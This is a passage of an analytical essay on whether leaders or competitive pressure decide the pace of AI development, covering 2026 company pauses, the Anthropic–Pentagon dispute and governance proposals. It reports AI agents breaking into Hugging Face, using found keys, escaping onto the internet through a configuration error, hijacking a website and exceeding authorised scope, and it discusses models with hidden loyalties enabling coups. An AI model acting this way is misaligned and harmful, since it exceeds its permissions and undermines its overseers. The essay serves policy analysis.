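Averages are even less informative about rare, extreme leaders. If one leader in 200 were willing and able to end constitutional government permanently, about 75% of random samples of 57 leaders would include none. Jones and Olken also assume that the quality of leaders follows a bell curve. We cannot tell from a good estimate of the difference between two ordinary leaders whether that assumption holds for the very worst.

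## Who or what decided when AI companies slowed down or pressed on

The leading AI companies have changed chief executives too rarely for a study like the one of national leaders who died in office. But several companies with different chief executives have faced similar pressure, which allows a rough version of the substitution test. The test is only rough because chief executives copy one another and no two companies face quite the same pressure.

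### Five days at OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. The board had full formal authority to do this. A non-profit controlled the company, so investors could not vote to overrule the directors. Yet within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

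More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman. The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted Altman out. Investors were about to buy employees' shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him.

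One explanation is that Altman had built the company and many of its staff were loyal to him, so a less popular head might have stayed dismissed. The other is that any board would have lost, because it needed staff and money it did not control. The employees were in a similar position to the soldiers in Singh's account of coups. Anyone who resigned alone would lose a job and perhaps a fortune in shares, but if 700 left together, they would still be colleagues at Microsoft the following week. In their letter, the employees mentioned Microsoft's assurance that it had jobs for all of them.

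To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether the staff would have revolted over the removal of a different chief executive, given the same share sale and the same offer from Microsoft. Many employees backed Altman publicly over the weekend, before Microsoft announced its offer, so the offer cannot be the whole explanation. But they already knew about the share sale, so it may have influenced them.

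WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust and not from concern about safety or the pace of development, though many observers had seen it as a fight between caution and speed. The new board had commissioned the review, and OpenAI published only a summary. The dismissal is therefore better evidence about who can remove the head of an AI company than about who decides how fast the company moves.

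The staff letter fits what Skinner called countercontrol, but it protected the chief executive from the board that was supposed to check him. It worked because OpenAI could not run without its staff. A similar letter would be less effective at a company where AI did most of the research.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic tried to bind itself in advance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called the change the policy's most significant update yet.

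Amodei ran Anthropic both when it made the promise and when it dropped it, so a change of leader cannot explain the reversal. His surroundings did change, which favours the environmental view under the substitution test, although people can also change their minds.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. The first was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was not enough to prove them dangerous. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The second reason was that governments had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. Third, Anthropic doubted that a single company could meet the strictest requirements. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which judged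 that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

A company would struggle to measure danger even if it had no rivals. But this difficulty is a poor reason to give up a promise to pause, since Anthropic said it had applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt. Its uncertainty about the danger mainly weakened its case for asking others to do the same. The other two reasons concern the social environment, and any head of the company would have faced both.

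Anthropic still had a choice. It considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It could also have kept its promise to pause and accepted that it might one day have to stop. Anthropic did not mention that promise in its announcement, so it did not explain there why it ruled this option out.

A company benefits from saying that competition left it no choice, because the industry then seems responsible for the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure. He found the newspaper's account oversimplified but not wrong. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, though some outsiders thought the promise was binding.

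The costs fit the environmental view. Anthropic had applied its middle level of safeguards since May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, but it restructured the policy before reaching the levels at which compliance might have been ruinous. The company's forecasts from early 2026 would help show how much competition mattered. If it expected its next model to trigger an open-ended halt while rivals carried on, competition is a good explanation. If it expected no halt, its leaders gave up the promise mainly to keep their options open.

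Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires the company to publish nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Publishing these may restrain the company's leaders, but they now have more room to decide when to stop. So even if outside pressure caused the change, the change made it more important who leads the company.

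### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. The first pause followed a July attack in which a swarm of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also moving resources towards safety.

The reason for the second pause is less clear. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, OpenAI announced it on 25 September, a few hours after revealing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites over the summer. In one case, the agents found keys that gave access to Education Department data, though they collected only public information. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), instead attributes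 the pause to a research model that used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access.

If OpenAI paused to repair a system that a model had just escaped, the pause is weak evidence about Altman, because almost any company head would have done the same. But the agents had visited the government websites months earlier, so if the pause began within hours of the disclosure, it would look more like a response to publicity. OpenAI's internal messages could show whether it had already decided to pause when it made the disclosure.

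OpenAI's response to incidents it kept quiet would also help show why it paused. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents, and that company officials kept this secret. If OpenAI paused only after incidents that were about to become public, outside attention probably determined the timing. If it also paused after equally serious incidents that nobody outside the company knew about, its leaders' concern about safety becomes a better explanation.

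The second pause was short. Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement, once OpenAI had barred internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. If a company leads its rivals by three months, six days is about 7% of its lead. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nevertheless wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI statement published on 30 November, that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost". The pause also covered evaluation of the most capable models, so it may have disrupted more work than its length suggests.

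OpenAI gave up more when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders would not have seen those results, so the company had some room to release the model anyway. The decision is therefore better evidence of its leaders' caution than a pause to repair a leak is.

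But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. After a summer of incidents, a product that exceeded its instructions could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits. If a rival under the same scrutiny had obtained similar test results and released its model anyway, that would suggest the decision depended on who was in charge.

### Agreeing to slow down

Staff at AI companies asked for a slower pace before their employers did. In July employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei adopted the phrase in September for the first of his two essays. Employees are part of every leader's social environment, but they do not always press for the same thing. OpenAI's staff had used their influence in 2023 to restore a leader, and employees were now using theirs to ask for restraint.

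Amodei said he changed his mind about the speed of development because AI had begun to accelerate the work of building more AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He wrote that every leading company should act as though the attack had happened to it, so one company's accident had become part of its rivals' environment.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said that some forms of coordination between companies faced legal obstacles and would need government support.

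Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promises, but their presence does not slow development. So the only step that Anthropic took alone in September slowed it little or not at all. This is consistent both with competition limiting what Amodei could do and with his own explanation of the first step, which was that nobody would believe a promise to slow down unless outsiders could verify it.

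Altman replied that the evaluators were a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI posted that "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He also said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

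These men's statements are a poor guide to what their companies did. According to another Outlook India article, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Musk agreed with Amodei but did not announce a policy. Zuckerberg disagreed but reported a delay, so his conduct looks much more like the others' than his statements do. Someone who considered only the statements might conclude that the person in charge made the difference, because Zuckerberg's were the exception.

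Altman's promise to match Anthropic is also hard to interpret. Both companies faced frightening incidents, worried employees and growing pressure from politicians, so they might have reached the same policy independently. Altman said pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI for weeks. But he might have done nothing about evaluators if Amodei had not gone first, in which case the similar decisions would be evidence of Amodei's influence. If OpenAI had plans for permanent evaluators before Amodei's essay appeared, shared pressure would be the better explanation.

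Both companies may have done less than they promised. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators fully the same access as employees, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. If he is right, commercial pressure has weakened the commitment without anyone openly withdrawing it.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI itself. Amodei was therefore calling for the industry to slow down while his own company sped up. A delay also holds back more progress than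 it used to, because six weeks now bring as much progress as 12 weeks did a year ago.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, this delay is not known to have been forced by an incident, which makes it the best evidence from 2026 that it matters who is in charge. If US companies are usually about three months apart, six weeks is nearly half of a typical lead.

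The personal explanation still depends heavily on Amodei's own account. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. But on 26 October the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Securities law penalises false statements in such a document, which made the claim more credible than an essay could have, so even the blogger believes that Anthropic postponed something.

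Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the essay, but the earlier disclosure also weakens this evidence, because investors had been able to read about the delay for a month. Some funds had to buy the shares anyway, because the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes at that day's close.

UA.News reported that Anthropic continued smaller research runs, which would make up for part of the delay. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. These moves may be a stronger sign of changed priorities than the delay, since they leave fewer engineers to improve the models' capabilities.

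Anthropic meanwhile released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of uncertain origin, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Both companies kept releasing models, and outsiders do not know whether Google postponed any training. Contrasting a cautious Amodei with a reckless Google would therefore compare Anthropic's training with Google's releases.

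Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a large part of its lead of several months. In that same February, the company had dropped the promise to pause on the grounds that its rivals and governments had not followed. Competition evidently still left its leaders some room to choose, since they then delayed a release when their rivals had not done so either.

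Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. If a company trained four such models a year (an invented figure), a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research for 56 days a year, and a 60- to 90-day wait would keep it out for 240 to 360.

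Amodei is asking for a law that would make everyone wait at least four times as long as he has made his own company wait. The environmental view explains this well, since a long wait would put Anthropic at much less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to wait too. But he describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. If Anthropic adopted the 60-day wait while its rivals adopted none, that would show competition had constrained him less than the present gap suggests.

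Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. They complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Landymore was unimpressed, writing in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

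The joke is fair about OpenAI, because Altman can slow his own company and had done so in September. But he cannot slow Google or Anthropic, and he has an interest in stressing this because it makes continuing seem responsible. Shared standards would test his sincerity. A leader who wants to slow down but fears being overtaken should accept strict limits that also bind his rivals, so looking for reasons to reject them would suggest that he was using competition as an excuse.

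Amodei also faces a test in January, because he has promised to extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress on security. If a rival releases a much better model and Anthropic begins training with its security goals unmet, competition will have determined the length of the delay. If Anthropic extends the delay while falling behind, its leaders will have determined it.

### Claude and the Pentagon

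Anthropic's dispute with the American defence department was about how the military could use an existing model. The company signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the negotiations failed.

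In February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the defence department designated the company a supply chain risk. This designation lets the department remove a supplier's products from its systems and bar contractors from using them in work for the department. The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

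The courts reached opposite results on the two designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found one illegal, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

Part of the difference lay in the wording of the laws. The conservative opinion site PJ Media explains in *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) that the law in the San Francisco case concentrates on adversaries who might sabotage a system. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. This broader law applied to the company's conduct regardless of its motives. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's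 *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic because it had criticised them, which would make the designation a choice by particular people. The majority in Washington thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse military tasks. If the majority was right, any defence department that depended on the model might have done the same.

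Both explanations could be true, because officials may have had a good reason and a bad one. To weigh them, we would have to know how the department treated a supplier that set similar limits without criticising it in public. OpenAI is close to such a case. Hours after the government's announcement in February, Altman said OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department, one that banned mass domestic surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. If those terms were as strict as Anthropic's, the different treatment supports Lin's explanation. If in practice they allowed every lawful use, the different treatment supports the majority's.

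The same comparison helps show how much Amodei mattered. He refused to give way and Altman signed, although both faced the same customer in the same week. This is unusually close to the substitution test. But Altman may have received terms that the department had refused Amodei, and Anthropic's refusal may have changed what the department would offer next.

Anthropic could also afford to refuse. The contract was worth about 0.25% of what it raised by listing its shares in November, although the designation also threatened its business with defence contractors. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have had to give in, regardless of who ran it.

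Neither side gained complete control of the technology. Anthropic kept its restrictions because no court ordered it to remove them, but it could not make the department accept them. The department could exclude Claude but could not compel Anthropic to supply a version without limits. The department did not want a company's engineers deciding which lawful missions its software would support, and Anthropic did not want to rely on officials to decide what was lawful. Pettit would recognise both complaints, since he thinks power over someone else's choices is a problem even when its holder means well.

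The law determined who could exclude whom, but judges had to interpret it. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic would have won if one of her two colleagues had agreed. All three judges had the same statute and evidence, so the result depended partly on who was on the panel.

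Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review. Whatever the courts decide, its refusal may affect its own role in war more than it affects how AI is used there. If the department obtains autonomous weapons or surveillance tools of the same kind from another company, Anthropic will have been as replaceable as Steinbeck's tractor driver. But if other suppliers hold to the same limits, or the department cannot find a model as good, the decision of one company's leaders will have changed what the military can do.

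## What each view implies for governing advanced AI

Whether Anthropic could keep its limits on Claude depended on a contract, two laws and the judges who interpreted them. Governments could settle more such questions in advance. People who fear particular controllers want rules that bind whoever is in charge. Those who worry about diffuse control would rather change the pressures on everyone. These aims can conflict, most of all over whether AI should be developed in one place or many.

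### Binding whoever is in charge

A leader with obedient machines needs few accomplices, but a law can make other people's cooperation necessary again. Forethought recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge who could veto them. In an AI company, different teams would control different stages of development, and nobody could use a model without its safeguards unless colleagues agreed.

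Approval rules block the last step of a seizure of power, when one person gives the order. Software can enforce these rules from day to day, but only courts and legislators can stop a leader from changing the software. Suppose an unlawful order needs three approvals, and each official would refuse with probability 70%, independently of the others. The probability that all three approve is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the leader first replaces them with loyalists who would each refuse with probability 10%, it rises to 73%. These figures are invented, but they show that the rule offers little protection if the leader also chooses the approvers.

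AI that refuses unlawful orders would serve as a check in place of the soldiers and officials who might have refused them. It would stop a leader from openly filling the army or civil service with obedient machines. Developers enforce such refusals through training and through contracts that limit what customers may ask for. They also have to review how people use a model over time, because each request in a plot can look innocent on its own. For example, someone who asks for the weak points in a computer network may want to repair it or attack it.

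A head of state can defeat this safeguard by insisting on obedience. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a June fact sheet, describes a chain of command that runs from voters through the president to the soldier. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting constitutional protections. Accountability works while the chain consists of people who can refuse a plainly illegal order. If machines replace most of them, it comes too late, because a president who has seized power can prevent any trial.

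A supplier's contract terms constrain a government less than they seem to. Forethought points out that a government cannot change those terms on its own. But it can buy from another supplier, as the Pentagon could when Anthropic refused to change its terms.

Audits for secret loyalties could catch a tampered model before an army or ministry installs it. Forethought wants independent auditors to inspect the model's internals, its training data, the code and the record of who changed it. Developers could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty that was there from the start.

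Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, examined four kinds of defence: securing the computers on which developers build AI, checking the training data, examining the finished model, and monitoring it in use. They judged all four significantly underdeveloped and doubted that market incentives alone would lead companies to pay for better ones. Companies work hard to prevent outages because customers notice them at once, but a model's hidden loyalty does a company no financial harm until somebody finds it.

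Banerjee and Aarne therefore look to the American government. They propose test attacks by its intelligence agencies, voluntary security standards, a centre where companies and agencies share warnings, and new research programmes. These measures would protect the government against a disloyal supplier or a foreign spy, but they would do less to protect the public against a disloyal president, because those agencies answer to the president. Someone could also defeat an audit by controlling what the auditors see, or by having such a large technical lead that outsiders cannot follow the work.

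Wider access to leading systems prevents a small group from gaining capabilities that nobody else can match. Forethought would vary access by capability. It would usually share AI for political and military strategy widely, and where that was too dangerous, it would still give access to all political parties and some foreign governments. The people who protect important computer systems would get AI with hacking skills before anyone else. AI that designs weapons would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee it.

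Companies already share access to their models by selling it, and a regulator could require them to share more. A company could get around such a requirement by keeping its best model for internal use. Access is also less useful to people who cannot afford the computing power to run many copies. Companies have a legitimate reason to restrict a dangerous model, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is being cautious or keeping an advantage for itself.

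Buying from several suppliers limits how far one secret loyalty can spread. Procurement officials would enforce a rule requiring this, and legislators would check the contracts. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of delivering a compromised system (another invented figure). An army with one supplier has a 10% chance that all its machines are compromised. With three independent suppliers, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one supplier's machines are compromised rises to 27%.

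Buying an army's machines from three suppliers is a good trade-off only if the uncompromised machines would stop the compromised ones. If they would stand aside, a small compromised force might be enough to overthrow the government. The army therefore also has to decide what the other machines should do when some of them turn on the government. Using three suppliers gives little protection if they all build on the same underlying model.

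Someone who wants to seize power may try to remove these safeguards first. Forethought expects the safeguards to help anyway, because removing some would hurt other powerful people, who could resist, and because it is harder to justify scrapping a safeguard that hardly slows anyone's work. Forethought also argues that nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have reason to want protection. This should persuade the many politicians who will never come close to such a position, but is less likely to persuade a sitting president or the head of the leading AI company, who can already make a good guess about who will be in one.

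### Changing the pressures on everyone

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to train a more powerful model. If one trains while the other waits, the one that trains gains 3 and the other loses 3. If both train, each loses 2 because of the added danger, and if both wait, neither gains or loses anything. Whatever its rival does, each company does better by training, since 3 is better than 0 and −2 is better than −3. So both train, and both end up worse off than if they had both waited.

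A fine of 4 for training would reverse this. Training would then give a company −1, compared with 0 for waiting, if its rival waited, and −6, compared with −3 for waiting, if its rival trained. But the fine has to apply to both companies, because one that held only itself to the limit would wait alone and lose 3. Competitors who agree privately to slow down may break competition law, and their agreement does not bind newcomers. A national law solves these problems at home but leaves foreign companies free to continue, so a lasting limit on pace would require states to agree and to have some way to check what happens in one another's data centres.

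Liability influences the same decision by making a company pay for harm to others. Suppose an early release would earn a company $100 million but raise the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected harm is $200 million, so a company that had to pay for all of it would wait. But a company that owned only $5 billion could pay no more than that, so its expected bill would be $50 million and it would release the model. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the expected harm and the company's expected bill, if an insurer would cover such a loss.

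One company can't create this incentive for the whole industry by promising to pay for its own accidents, because careless rivals would still pay nothing. Legislators and courts have to make every company liable. Even then, liability works better for accidents than for gradual disempowerment. A family harmed when a cyberattack cuts power to a hospital can show a court what it lost, but a citizen who loses influence because her government no longer needs her taxes could hardly prove how much she lost or which company was responsible.

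Independent audits of safety practices change the rewards for being careful. If customers and investors cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, the careful company pays for its testing and gets no credit. A credible audit would let it prove that it is more careful. The company cannot do this alone because outsiders doubt its word, and they can usefully compare it with its rivals only if those rivals undergo a similar audit.

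Bargaining over data would give ordinary people something to withhold. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, start from an old problem in economics. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, however much it cost to produce. Societies have dealt with this through copyright, patents, secrecy and public funding. Vincent and colleagues think AI weakens such protections by making it easy to extract the useful part of what others have published, so the gains would go to the few companies with enough money and computing power to exploit that information.

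One proposal is for journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to form organisations that negotiate with AI companies over payment and permitted uses, because one person has too little bargaining power. Suppose a million writers' work adds $1 billion to the value of a model, but the writers cover much the same ground, so losing any one of them would cost the company only $10. A writer negotiating alone could then get at most $10. If all million withheld their work together, the company would lose $1 billion, so they could bargain for up to $1,000 each.

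Such a group may look like an illegal cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask competition authorities to declare which arrangements are lawful. They do not think top-down regulation will be enough by itself, because AI companies have political influence and national rules are hard to coordinate. They also do not expect open models to solve the problem as long as the best closed models stay ahead and using models profitably requires capital.

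Companies can undermine the writers' bargaining by taking text from the web without asking, so Vincent and colleagues also want producers to block that access. A greater danger is that AI companies will need less new human writing as models learn more from their own output or from experiments. Writers would then be like workers whose jobs a machine can do. High prices for data could also favour the richest developers, which would defeat the purpose unless small companies got better terms.

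Governments could try to use laws to keep people necessary even where machines could replace them. A country might allow only human officials to arrest someone or certify an election, and Forethought wants staff at AI companies to keep their influence over development even after AI could do their jobs. A leader who depends on ten thousand officials has to keep them willing to cooperate. But neither companies nor countries can easily do this alone, because a company that employs people it does not need has higher costs than its rivals, and a country may fear falling behind its neighbours.

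A ruler's need for people is also weaker when it comes only from a law than when the work can't be done without them. A ruler who dismissed all the farmers would starve, but one who repealed a rule requiring human clerks would save money. Such rules therefore need defenders who would lose something by their repeal and still have the power to resist it.

### Illinois, Brussels and the White House

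The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to disclose their safety practices, but Illinois went further by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

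The main requirements of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an auditor each year from 2028. The company and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, and can pick a more lenient one the following year.

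The audit mainly tests whether a company keeps promises it wrote itself. The company may weaken its plan as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, as long as it explained why.

Illinois imposes similar duties on every large developer, whoever runs it, which fits the environmental view. But the penalties are too small to change incentives much. The Senate's text caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and $3 million is 0.006% of a year's sales for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The bill gives victims no new right to sue, but it doesn't affect their existing rights.

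The bill is less suited to preventing a power grab. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers models that give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of their developer or user. If a chief executive builds a model that obeys only him and directs it himself, the model has not escaped its developer's control, and a human is overseeing its crimes. The plot may therefore fall outside the definition unless it involves weapons of mass destruction. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

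The protections for staff come closer to what the controller view requires. Employees who work on catastrophic risks may report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. The company must also offer an anonymous internal channel and normally share the reports with its directors and officers, but it need not share a report with a director or officer accused in it.

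The federal government might not leave such state laws in place. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), another fact sheet from June, mentions a December 2025 executive order against what it called an inconsistent and costly set of state rules. Companies have a fair complaint if fifty states each demand a different audit. The Illinois bill partly addresses this complaint by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal rule, if that rule also requires independent audits.

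The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its developer to reduce serious risks, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion, or 500 times the higher Illinois fine.

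These powers also fit the environmental view, since any developer that wants European customers faces the same possible loss. They give much less protection against a small group that takes power with a model it never sells, because the Act's rules mostly apply once a model reaches the market, and it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) object that regulators treat AI as a product. They argue that the Act's requirements resemble product-safety law and give too little weight to who gains power earlier, when developers choose a model's design and abilities. They would treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses, and design checks between all four, without claiming that these systems are persons. Even so, calling a system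 an actor could make it easier for its owner to deny responsibility for what it does, though their call for checks between institutions does not depend on the label.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text at length. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, let an outside auditor or evaluator assess it, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The signatories add that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

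According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies will meet to agree on standards, and the accord creates no common auditor and requires no single testing method. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord places responsibility on each company and relies on the people who run it, which makes sense only if the right people are in charge. Its main check on them is the board committee, which may prove as weak as OpenAI's board did in 2023. The accord also does little about competition. None of its four promises limits the pace of development, and a company that breaks one risks its reputation but faces no fine.

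The White House has since added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a report from 3 December, lists an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January as well. Deadlines make the promises easier to check, because anyone can ask in January which companies have hired an auditor. If one has not, the others will learn that ignoring the accord has few consequences.

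Federal policy may still change. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the administration set up a voluntary scheme in June for officials to examine leading models before release, then in September endorsed what the president called self-policing. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, has until about the start of February to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

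### One joint project or several competing ones

Suppose the American government merged three leading AI companies, each only a few months ahead of the next, into one project. The companies would no longer be racing one another, so they could delay a dangerous model without losing customers to a rival, spend more on safety, and guard their models better against theft. Similarly, a single owner of both companies in the two-company example would not choose the outcome in which both lose.

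The merger would also put control in one place, and whoever held it would have abilities that nobody outside could match. Forethought adds that outsiders would lack the knowledge to audit the project for secret loyalties, and the army could no longer use one company's systems to watch another's. Without competitors, the project would have one less reason to share its best models with customers. A single flaw could affect every system the government used.

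If the companies instead stay separate, their three heads can expose or resist one another, but each has a reason to cut corners.

Whether merging AI companies reduces the total risk depends partly on why they are rushing. Suppose, using invented figures, that with three companies the yearly chance of a disaster caused by haste is 4% and the chance of a successful power grab is 1%. If merging them lowers the first to 1% and raises the second to 3%, the total falls from about 5% to about 4%, and the merger looks worthwhile. But if most of the haste comes from a race with China, merging American companies might lower the chance of disaster only to 3%, and the total would rise to about 6%.

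Someone who worries about who controls AI would say that merging three AI companies into one project hands a would-be ruler what he would otherwise have to build or steal. Someone who worries about control being spread among competitors can reply that careful leaders won't protect us if competition forces all three companies to hurry, and that Congress and the courts can supervise one project more easily than three. The first can answer that supervisors need their own experts and computing power, and that a project with all the best AI may soon understand its supervisors better than they understand it. The second can answer that if three companies were racing to equip the same army, supervisors would have no time to understand any of them.

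The environmental view leaves open whether to merge the AI companies, and the fear of an intelligence curse is another reason to keep them apart. A state that owned the only advanced AI project, and drew most of its revenue from it, would need its citizens less than one that taxed three companies.

Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless other risks make it necessary, and preparing safeguards in case it happens. It prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to what the centralised project builds. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the project, and no official inside it could decide too much alone. These safeguards would have to be in place before AI projects are merged, because the head of the merged project would have the means and motive to resist them.

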